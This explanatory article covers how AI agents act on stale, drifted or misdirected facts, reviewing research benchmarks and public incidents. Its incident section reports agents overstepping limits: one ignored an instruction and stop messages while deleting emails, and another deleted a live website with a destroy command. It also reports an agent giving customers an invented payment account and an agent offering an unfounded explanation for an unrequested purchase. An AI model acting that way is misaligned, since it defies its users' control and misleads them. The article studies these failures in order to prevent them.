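# Freezing Verified Facts in Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows

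## What does it mean to freeze a fact in an agent's workflow?

Freezing a fact in an AI agent's workflow means storing a value the agent has checked, so that every later step uses exactly that value and the software reports any mismatch. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The fact might be a price, an email address or a spending limit. Agents often read such a fact minutes or days before they act on it, and the real value can change in the meantime. An agent can also alter its own copy while summarising and rewriting its notes. Freezing protects the copy from the agent's alterations, but the copy still goes out of date if the real value changes.

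### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent keeps no memory between calls. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes it as "a stateless service" that turns an input text into an output text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that holds the instructions, the tools and the loop. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, for example to read a record or send an email. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model only emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation.

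*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The text the model receives at a given step is its context, which includes the results of earlier tool calls.

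In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the prompt matches exactly. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex therefore adds a message about the change, where it can, and leaves the earlier text alone. A price that the agent read near the start stays in the context word for word, even if the actual price has since changed, until Codex compacts the conversation. Codex does this when a long task fills the context, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and the agent continued from that. By January 2026, OpenAI's server returned a list containing an encrypted item in place of readable text.

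A tool result is a snapshot. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that maintains the files of a small web shop. The agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because its context still holds the 100. An ordinary harness doesn't link the copied text to the file it came from, a gap that Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, tries to address.

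### An order for 40 chairs

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 40 chairs for a client, for at most 6,000 euros, and to email the client the details. At 09:00 the agent reads the supplier's product page and the client's entry in the customer database. It works on other parts of the job until 09:40, when it places the order and sends the email.

| Fact | What the agent read at 09:00 | What holds at 09:40 |
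|---|---|---|
| Unit price | 140 euros | 155 euros |
| Total for 40 chairs | 5,600 euros | 6,200 euros |
| Client's contact | the original contact's address | a new contact's address |
| Delivery date | 12 June | 26 June |
| Spending limit | 6,000 euros | 6,000 euros |

Each fact has a source of record, meaning the database, page or person with the authoritative current value. The supplier's system is the source for the price and delivery date, the customer database for the contact, and the manager for the limit. Placing the order and sending the email are commits, meaning steps that take effect in the outside world. An agent that relies on its context at 09:40 exceeds its spending limit by 200 euros, writes to someone who no longer handles the matter, and promises the chairs two weeks before they will arrive.

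### Four failures

A stale fact is a value in the agent's context that no longer matches the source of record. The 140 euros become stale when the supplier changes the price, and so does 12 June when the delivery moves. Liu and colleagues put the condition in symbols. Let R be a resource such as the product page, let oᵢ be the observation that the agent got by reading R at step i, and let Cʲ be its context at a later step j. Then

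stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cʲ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An observation is stale if it remains in the context but a new read of the same resource would return something different. A stale observation is not always harmful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, point out that a price can rise from 42,000 to 43,500 and still be below an authorisation threshold. For the chairs, any unit price up to 150 euros keeps the total within 6,000, so if the price rose to 145, the agent's copy would be stale but the decision to buy would be as sound as before. However, an email that quoted the old price of 140 euros would be wrong. Li and colleagues deal with this by recording, field by field, which outputs of a step depend on which inputs.

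Copy drift is a change in the agent's copy of a fact while the source stays the same. Suppose the supplier's delivery date remains 12 June throughout the task. At 09:20 the harness condenses a history that has grown too long, and the summary says "delivery mid-June". Twenty minutes later the agent needs a date for the email and writes 15 June, which the supplier never offered. A check for changes to the source since 09:00 would miss this error. To catch it, software has to compare the date in the outgoing email with the date the agent originally read.

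A changed reference is a name, link or screen position that now points to something other than what the agent checked. For example, an agent might plan to email "the client's main contact" and let the mail tool look up the address when it sends the message. If the main contact changes between the agent's check at 09:00 and the send at 09:40, the email goes to someone the agent never looked up. The client may want this, but not if the email contains something meant only for the first person. If the agent had saved the address itself, it would have had a stale fact instead, and the email would have gone to the old contact.

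Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, who tested ten agents that operate web browsers, give a condition for this kind of misdirected action. Write s_c for the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u for its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) for the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action is misdirected when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

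The same command now binds to a different target. A page change alone is not enough, since many changes leave the target alone. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area where a reader would click to continue, so an agent that chose its click a moment earlier opens the advertisement. Jiang and colleagues also count values as targets, such as a price that refreshes while the confirmation button looks the same. On that reading, the two conditions overlap. If "Order 40 chairs at the current price" means 5,600 euros at 09:00 and 6,200 at 09:40, the command is both misdirected and based on a stale price. "Order 40 chairs at 140 euros each" avoids this problem because it fixes the price, which the supplier has to accept or refuse.

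An approval mismatch is a difference between what a person approved and what the agent carries out. Here, the manager approved up to 6,000 euros and the order costs 6,200. A mismatch can also occur within the limit. If the manager had approved a screen showing 40 chairs, 5,600 euros and 12 June, and the price had then risen only to 148 euros a chair, the order would cost 5,920 euros. That is under the limit, but it isn't the order the manager saw. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a record-keeping system for agent workflows in which later work depends explicitly on the facts and authorisations behind it. When one of those changes, the system invalidates the dependent work and repeats only what is necessary. If the manager's approval were treated as dependent on the price, it would lapse when the price changed.

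### The check-to-use gap

The forty minutes between the reading and the order are a check-to-use gap, the time between reading a fact and acting on it. In computer security the usual name is time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) already treated the name as one in use. In its example, a user's program asks the operating system to read data into a stretch of memory. The system checks that the memory belongs to the user, then queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the user changes its address to one inside the operating system. When the transfer runs, the user's data overwrite the system's instructions.

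Twenty years later, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger defined the flaw generally as a program checking a characteristic of an object and then acting as if that characteristic still held when it does not. They used the term "binding flaw" for cases in which a name stops pointing to the object that the program checked. For example, a privileged Unix program checks that the user may write to the file /tmp/X and then opens /tmp/X. Between the two steps, an attacker deletes the file and gives its name to the system's password file, so the program opens the password file instead. This can happen because Unix looks up a path name again each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, the number that the system assigns when a program opens a file, refers directly to the file, and another program cannot redirect it. An agent gets some of the same protection by keeping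 a customer's permanent ID instead of the phrase "main contact".

These early cases all involve an attacker. CWE, the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses a broader definition, which requires only that the state of a resource "can change between the check and the use" in a way that invalidates the check. This includes a supplier changing a price after an agent has checked it but before the agent uses it.

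In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) place the gap for agents between successive tool calls. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, chat, travel and office software, and excluded tasks about planted instructions and those with a single tool call, which left 66. They reviewed these by hand and found 56 in which an early call reads something that could change before a later call relies on it. This count doesn't measure how often prices or calendars actually change at the wrong moment. The gaps were also short, averaging 1.7 seconds between vulnerable calls in the chat environment, whereas a forty-minute gap would give a supplier far more time to change a price.

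### Holding the copy fixed, or the world

People use "freezing" for two different operations. The first keeps the agent's copy of a fact fixed. The harness stores the value outside the text that the model rewrites, and later steps fetch it from there. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for agents that carry out scientific work, applies a strict form of this to documents such as research plans. Freezing a document fixes one version of it. Anyone who wants to amend it must state a reason and open a new draft, and the software computes the differences itself instead of accepting a summary of them.

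This prevents copy drift. If the harness stores "12 June" at 09:00, the email at 09:40 will say 12 June, even if a summary has blurred the date. But the chairs now arrive on 26 June, so the frozen copy ensures that the client gets the wrong date. Without the frozen copy, the agent might have reopened the product page for another reason and picked up the new date by chance. An agent that must use the stored value will ignore the new date even if it sees it, unless the software compares the two.

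*Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured something close to this by giving eight models 200 office workflows, such as finding an account, adding a note to it, changing its renewal date and emailing its owner. In 18% of the workflows that began with the right account or other item, the agents later switched to a wrong one. A lock that reused the first choice at every later step reduced this to zero. A second test planted a wrong choice before the first step, in 1,280 runs for each setup. The agents took 907 wrong actions without the lock and 2,746 with it, and no workflow succeeded with the lock. On Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, the count rose from 52 to 442. A planted error is wrong from the start, whereas a stale price was once right, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but a lock would also keep reusing the old price after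 it had changed. Going back to the original instruction with a second, cheap model call cut the wrong actions to 189, though the agents then stopped to ask needless questions 2,056 times, compared with 743 without any defence.

The other operation keeps the fact itself from changing. A lock prevents anyone else from changing a record until the agent has finished with it, and CWE recommends taking the lock before the check, so that the program uses the same thing it checked. A reservation sets 40 chairs aside. A quote commits the supplier to 140 euros until, say, noon. If the list price rises to 155 before then, the agent can ignore the change because the quote is now the source of record for this order.

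An agent can hold a source fixed only if whoever controls it agrees. A supplier may well agree to hold a price by giving a quote, but a client won't delay replacing a member of staff because an agent is halfway through an email. Jiang and colleagues note that browsers give an outside program no standard way to pause a page while the program decides what to do. Locks also make other people wait, and forty minutes is a long time to keep a supplier out of its own price list. Holding the source fixed also doesn't prevent copy drift, since an agent with a valid quote for 140 euros can still write 104 in the email.

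If nothing keeps the source from changing, the agent can still detect a change with a version check, which allows an action only if the source is still at the version the agent read. Li and colleagues require this check immediately before payments, device commands and irreversible database writes, even when their system has already judged the earlier computation valid.

### The fact record

All of this needs somewhere to keep the details. A fact record is a stored entry with a value, its source, the version or time at which the agent read it, and how long the agent may rely on it. For the chair price it might look like this:

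| Field | Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 140 euros per chair | comparing the figure in the order or email with the figure read |
| Source | supplier's product page, item number | reading the same thing again |
| Version or time | page version 31, read at 09:00 | a version check before the order |
| Reliance period | until 09:15 | forcing a new read after that time |

Li and colleagues call the corresponding entry in their system a task fact. It has eleven fields, and the additions include a fingerprint for quick comparison, a status (valid, renewed or invalid) and a list of the earlier facts from which the system derived this one. That list matters for the 5,600 euros because the agent calculated this total from the unit price of 140 euros, so the total becomes invalid if the unit price does. Concord's entries include the part of the source that the agent actually read,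 so that an edit elsewhere in a long file does not invalidate the observation.

The reliance period is the hardest field to fill in because it depends on how fast the fact tends to change. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), a study of when agents should call a tool again, contrasts stock prices, which may need rechecking every few seconds or minutes, with the list of United Nations members, which may need it only once a year. The fifteen-minute period in the table is a guess about one supplier.

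### What "verified" covers

A verified fact is a value that matched a source at a given time. *CarryOn* (2026), which trains agents to choose what to keep in context, uses the term this way for facts "actually supported by tool evidence" up to the step in question. This excludes values, such as prices, that the model guessed or made up, but the source itself can still be wrong. If a supplier meant to charge 410 euros and typed 140, the agent can still verify 140 as the listed price.

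The tool can also be at fault. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists calls that succeed but return a cached or stale snapshot among the ways tools mislead agents. A price from such a call is already out of date when it arrives, even though it carries a new time stamp of 09:00. A second read through the same cache would return 140 again, so the observation would not count as stale under Liu and colleagues' condition, which compares one read with another.

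*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, keeps two separate marks on every fact. One grades the evidence as unknown, partial or proven, and the other shows whether the source has changed since the system extracted the fact. A fact can be both proven and stale, like the chair price at 09:40, because the agent did read 140 euros but the product page has since changed. If an answer depends on any stale fact, EA-Graph rejects the query, however good the evidence was, and lists the sources that have changed. Under that rule, the agent would get no price from memory at 09:40, only a notice that the product page had changed and that it must read the page again.

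## What errors of this kind have been documented?

In November 2026 an AI agent put 72 eggs in an online grocery cart, although its user, an investor called Matt Smith, had not asked for any. Smith had given the agent a photo of his shopping list. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when Smith asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, which Smith then checked out, and that it could find no note explaining why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list. Smith answered that the list had no such line.

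None of the four failures fits this case. The eggs were an unexplained addition, with no earlier quantity that could go stale or drift, and the order matched the cart. The model's later explanation that it had misread the list was a guess, since it had only the text still in its context to go on. If the software had stored a source with every item, the entry for eggs would have either pointed to a line in the photo, which Smith could have checked, or had an empty source field. An empty field would have been reason enough to ask him before checkout.

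### Facts lost in a reset or a summary

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency tokens worth about $450,000 while trying to give about $300. Its builder, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, traced the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money.

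Then the session crashed because the name in one tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. Before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important to disk, but the crash bypassed that step. The agent's files survived, but none mentioned the 5%. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away from reading old transcripts, but not how many tokens it held. When someone asked for about $320, it bought tokens, checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million and treated them all as the new purchase.

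This is an extreme case of copy drift, in which the agent lost its copy of a fact while the wallet did not change. A version check would have allowed the transfer because the balance was correct and the agent had just read it. Software could have caught the error only by comparing the amount sent with the amount bought.

An instruction can disappear in the same way. That month Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot. The method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk. Between 18:00 and 18:03 she sent four messages questioning it or telling it to stop. They had no effect, so she ran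 to the computer to stop it. OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

Yue had not withdrawn her instruction, so this too was copy drift. It led to an approval mismatch, since she had approved suggestions but the agent carried out deletions. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was unsure of part of it. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files but may have missed one.

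### A command that changed its target

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live course website of DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live site and began to build everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

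While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live site. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", on the grounds that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev let it run, believing it would delete only the duplicates.

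This is a changed reference, because the same command had one target before the agent swapped the files and another afterwards. That meets Jiang and colleagues' condition for a misdirected action, except that the agent itself caused the change. The agent also deleted something other than what Grigorev had consented to. Comparing a list of the duplicates' permanent IDs with what the command was about to delete would have exposed the difference. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the site, had deleted the visible backups along with the database, but its staff found another copy and restored it 24 hours later.

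### Discontinued goods and an outdated wiki

Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature lets shoppers order from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. In late December 2025, Angie Chua, who runs a small stationery brand in California, noticed a batch of unusual orders from a buyforme.amazon address. Many were for discontinued or out-of-stock products, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026). Chua had never signed up for the programme. She cancelled several orders and refunded the customers.

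These orders relied on stale facts, since Amazon still offered goods that the shop had withdrawn. Amazon told EcommerceBytes that it checks the price of such items and confirms they are in stock on the brand's website. Modern Retail doesn't report when Amazon last checked or when Chua made the changes, so the check might have run too early, failed or read an old copy of the page. EcomCrew's *Amazon's "Buy for Me" Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* also reports complaints that shops received orders for a different or cheaper item than the customer had bought. The listing may have come to point to another product, which would be a changed reference, or Amazon's software may have matched the wrong product from the start.

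The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which let users pay a shop inside the chat until OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* criticises chatbot shopping in general for showing out-of-stock items but doesn't document a wrong purchase. One retail executive had wanted real-time stock data, which never arrived, but Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) puts more weight on disappointing sales. Stripe, a payment company, treats the problem as routine. Its *Handle out-of-stock and price failures* advises sellers to have fewer than 5% of purchase attempts fail because an item is unavailable, which is a target rather than a measured rate.

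After several outages of its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon stated that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was also a stale fact, although a person acted on it. Reading the wiki again would not have helped because the page itself was out of date. Amazon attributes the outage to its own systems, which let one team's error spread too far. The role of AI tools in the other outages is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the phrase was removed before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions a six-hour outage that week, but does not identify it as the one involving the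 wiki.

### An invented account and overwritten edits

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent took payments through Venmo, a payment app, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that "for a time" it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. The error was copy drift if the notes contained the real account and the agent later wrote down a different one, but not if the agent had never looked up the account, because then there was no verified fact to alter. Anthropic does not explain how the error arose, who noticed it or whether any money was lost, so the case cannot be placed under any of the four headings.

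Reports of agents overwriting people's edits are similarly hard to classify. In a forum thread, *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that corrected parts of a file had gone back to an earlier state. An agent could cause this by rewriting the file from a copy it read before the correction. But in a second thread, *Cursor randomly reverts code without consent... recurring*, Cursor's support staff call such reversions a "known issue" that can follow when someone stops an agent midway. In that case, the fault could lie in how the editor restores files. tianpan.co's *The Dual-Writer Race* describes the equivalent problem in a calendar, without citing an actual incident. An agent reads a meeting, the user changes it, and the agent's update then erases the user's change.

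### What the 86% figure measured

*Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study by Product.ai, which put the same 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The 86% is the share of questions with a "factual conflict", which could be a contradictory price, an outdated product presented as current, or a specification on which the assistants disagreed. A question could count as a conflict even if seven assistants gave the right price and one gave a wrong one.

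The headline therefore overstates how often a single assistant is wrong. Suppose each of the eight versions errs independently with probability p, and any error creates a conflict. The chance of a conflict is then 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which reaches 86% when p is about 22%. Real assistants do not err independently, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of their error rate. Still, when a price was wrong, the median error was $300. The assistants in the study only answered questions and bought nothing, and a wrong answer might have come from an old page, a misread page or no page at all.

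### Why few cases are public

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 72 eggs | the buyer, after delivery | unexplained addition |
| Token transfer | people on X, who alerted the builder | copy drift |
| Deleted emails | the owner, within minutes | copy drift, then approval mismatch |
| Deleted course website | the owner, that night, when the site was down | changed reference |
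| Discontinued goods | the shop owner, when orders arrived | stale fact |
| Outdated wiki | not stated | stale fact, with a person acting on it |
| Invented payment account | not stated | cannot be assigned |

In the cases where we know who discovered the error, its result was hard to miss. An agent that pays 148 euros for a chair instead of 140 leaves no obvious sign, and tianpan.co points out that an agent that has erased someone's edit still reports success. To find an error like this, someone has to compare the value the agent used with the source at that moment, and the source may have changed again since. People can also mistake visible signs of a problem for good news. Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, told Bloomberg that she did not worry about the strange "Buy for Me" orders at first because they brought in customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants'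 Products Without Their Consent* (2026), complaints from buyers then revealed problems with the listings.

Published reports also seldom include logs, and without them accounts of the same event differ. Pash attributes the token transfer to the lost session. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry marked as AI-generated, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) both attribute it to a misread instruction, but the first gives the sum as $441,000 and the second as about a quarter of a million dollars. Pash's explanation of the cause is the most credible because he could inspect the agent's files and transcripts. The two most detailed accounts, his and Grigorev's, come from engineers who investigated their own systems and chose to publish their mistakes. Such cases show that these failures happen, but they can't be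 used to estimate how often.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, a user whose agent makes a wrong purchase usually has little claim against the bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that when a consumer gives an agent bank account credentials, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Business payment orders and wire transfers generally bind the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Credit cards give consumers more recourse, because they can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

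Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does but set no procedure for disputes about agents, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, a blog post by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express in November 2026 as the only card provider that protects customers against an agent's wrong purchases. Finder reviewed the terms of five trading platforms that offer AI agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk with the customer. The US scheme that protects customers when a broker fails does not cover an agent's mistaken trades.

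The law is least settled on disputes between users and the companies that supply agents. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, according to what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa already requires agent providers to keep transaction-level records, and Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. A similar comparison for the 72 eggs would show that the user gave no instruction for the quantity in the cart.

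## Do agents notice when a fact changes during a task?

Agents often miss a change in a fact they have already read, unless the software shows them the new value. Nobody can tell from public incidents how often this happens, so researchers simulate workplaces, change a fact while an agent is working, and check whether the agent acts on the old value. The results differ sharply between tasks and models. In two experiments from 2026, Claude Opus 5 failed every time a clinic silently moved a session to another location, but succeeded every time an insurer silently changed a payment limit. The results depend largely on what sign of the change the agent gets, if any, such as an error, a message, a run of worse results, or the time on the clock.

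### Silent changes

In *EnvOS* (2026), Kadu, Gopal and colleagues tested agents that get no sign of a change. EnvOS is their framework for building tasks in which a record changes halfway through. Their synthetic office runs 14 services, including mail, a calendar, a clinic's booking site and an insurer's claims system. The model sees web pages as screenshots and text. At each step it receives a short memo and its most recent actions, not the full task history.

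The change must come after the agent first reads the record, because otherwise the agent reads the new value and has nothing stale to rely on. In the clinic task, the agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking site to find a suitable appointment. The site first serves a page with the session's location. When the agent next requests the booking form, the software changes that location in the clinic's database, once and without announcement. In the claims task, the agent opens a policy page that gives a reimbursement limit, and the limit changes when the agent goes on to the claim form. The software also logs whether each page reached the model, because a server can send a page that the model never receives.

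The original page stays available throughout and shows the new value to an agent that opens it again. The experiment varies only what the agent sees just before its final action. In the clinic task there are three versions:

- no extra information
- a reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record
- the same reminder and link, plus the current location

The claims task has two versions, one with no extra information and one that shows the current policy again. The policy gives the limit, but the agent has to work out the payment:

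approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

For example, a claim of 900 euros with a deductible of 100 leads to a payment of 800 if the limit is 1,000. If the limit drops to 700 while the agent is working, the correct payment is 700.

A program scores each run from the record the agent committed to the database. To pass, the agent must make the right booking or payment, submit only once, leave other records alone, and give a final report that matches the record. It doesn't have to go back to the source page. A run fails if it uses up its limit of 48 actions in the clinic or 40 in the claims system. Before running any model, Kadu and colleagues tested every task with scripts. They required a script that followed the correct route to succeed and one with a deliberate gap in its behaviour to fail. These checks guard against tasks that no agent could solve and tasks that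 an agent could pass without learning of the change.

### Clinic bookings and insurance claims

| Task and model | No extra information | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

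In the clinic, Opus 5 could do the task, since it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the current location in view. The reminder made little difference because the agent followed the link in only 1 of 16 runs. Showing the location may have helped both by putting a contradiction in front of the model and by saving it the actions needed to return to the session page. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

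On the insurance claims, Opus 5 asked for the policy again after the change in all ten unaided runs. Sonnet 5 did so in one and applied the old limit in nine. When the claims system showed Sonnet the current policy before approval, Sonnet paid the right amount in nine cases and reopened the policy record in eight.

The instructions may explain why Opus 5 checked in one task and not in the other. Kadu and colleagues point out that the claims instruction refers explicitly to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instruction has no equivalent phrase. An agent that reads "in force at approval" has a reason to look again at the end. The wording can't be a complete explanation, because Sonnet 5 received the same instruction and seldom looked. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the calculation and the number of actions allowed. The experiment didn't include a clinic task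 with the words "at the location that applies when you book", which would test the explanation directly. Only 21 of Sonnet's 51 clinic runs were complete at the study's cutoff, so the two Claude models can't be compared on that task.

### Which differences could be chance?

Each booking or claim went through every version of its task, so the researchers could compare results in pairs. Their test ignores pairs with the same result in both versions. If the display made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to favour either version. In the clinic, 13 pairs favoured showing the location over the reminder and link, and none went the other way. The probability of so lopsided a result by chance is

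p = 2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.00024

A study that runs many tests will sometimes get a small p-value by luck. To allow for this, Kadu and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 12 tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The clinic result's p-value rises to 0.0029, still well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Sonnet's improvement on the claims rests on eight pairs, all in favour of showing the policy. Its p-value of 0.0078 passes the test that the researchers registered in advance, but the corrected value of 0.078 is above the threshold. They chose the 12 tests after seeing the claims results, so they treat this correction as a check on the original analysis. The eight pairs are still fair evidence that the display helped Sonnet.

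Gemini improved on five claims and got worse on none (p = 0.0625). With only five pairs that differ, this test can't reach 0.05 even if all five differ in the same direction, so it remains unclear whether the display helps Gemini. It is also unclear whether the clinic reminder helps. It added two successes, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 36 points better than no reminder.

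### Small samples in a synthetic office

Opus 5 failed all 16 bookings, but it may sometimes notice a moved appointment. An agent that succeeded 17% of the time would fail all 16 in about one experiment in 20. Likewise, an agent that handled only three out of four limit changes would get ten out of ten in about one experiment in 18. Each model also attempted each version of a booking or claim only once, so we don't know how much its behaviour varies from run to run.

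The experiment also makes a fact change in nearly every run, straight after the agent has read it. Real suppliers and clinics are less hostile. The rate of errors in practice is roughly

P(error) = P(the fact changes in the gap) × P(the agent misses it) × P(the change matters)

EnvOS provides evidence about the middle term, the chance that an agent misses a change. If a supplier changed a price during one forty-minute gap in 100, an agent that missed every change would place one order in 100 at an old price. Calculating the office manager's risk therefore requires knowing how often the supplier changes its prices, and a synthetic office can't provide that rate. The short memo also limits how well the results apply to an agent that keeps its whole history, which might have more to compare with a new page or might trust the old page more.

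The grading is fairly reliable. A second program by the same team agreed with the grader on all 51 clinic runs, although it did not check that the appointment fitted the calendar. In a harder test, a Gemini agent created 39 deliberately damaged records of past runs. EnvOS passed 12 of these and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 sound records. The team disputes 19 of the expected verdicts. Errors at that rate in real runs could change a close result, but would be unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 2 against 15.

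### Changes that break the plan

In EnvOS, an agent can finish the task with the old value without noticing anything wrong. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the change disrupts the agent's plan, for instance because a tool returns an error or an action fails to have its expected effect. Each of the 227 tasks runs in a simulated environment and contains a trigger that alters the environment or removes a tool when a condition on the state, time or place is met. For example, ticket prices may change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight, or a route may close while it is arranging a delivery. In some tasks the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent passes only if it recognises this and tells the user.

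To check each task, one agent wrote a plan for the unchanged environment and another carried it out with the trigger active. The researchers kept the task only if the plan failed, so an agent that ignores the change can't pass by luck. An agent can notice the problem and still fail because it doesn't find another way to the goal, so the test measures more than noticing.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 35.39%. DeepSeek-V3.2 led the models with downloadable weights at 32.16%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 12.92%. When Hui and colleagues gave four of the models versions of the tasks without triggers, all four did better and their ranking changed, so a model's score in a fixed environment was a poor guide to its score in a changing one. Even with eight tries at each task and credit for any success, the best model solved fewer than half. These scores date from early 2026, and newer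 models have since replaced all the ones tested.

By comparing successful and failed runs, the researchers identified three recurring failures:

- **Stale-state execution.** The agent carries on with its old plan and repeats nearly the same call without reading the current state. In one case it kept requesting a route after the route had closed.
- **Misdiagnosis.** The agent sees that something failed but mistakes the cause. One agent treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to work around it.
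- **Missing verification.** The agent adapts to the change but doesn't check the result. One agent moved resources to where they were needed and stopped, although the new allocation still fell short of demand.

An error message can fail to alert an agent to a changed fact if the agent misdiagnoses the error. Suppose the furniture supplier rejects the order for 40 chairs because the price is now 155 euros. If the message is only "invalid request", the agent may try another date format, then another product code, and never reopen the product page. A message that included the new price would serve the same purpose as the location display in the clinic.

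Hui and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on examples from which they had removed these failures. Training raised its overall score from 10.57% to 27.17%, according to the main text, though a table elsewhere in the paper gives the final score as 25.11%. On the impossible tasks, its score rose from 10% to 61%. Its overall score is still well below those of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the abstract claims that it "outperforms frontier LLMs". The results fit the more modest claim that it beats many larger open models.

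### Changes announced in a message

Colleagues often announce a change, such as a new budget, in a message that the agent has to read. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test suite from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In ten of them, an email or team-chat message can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do.

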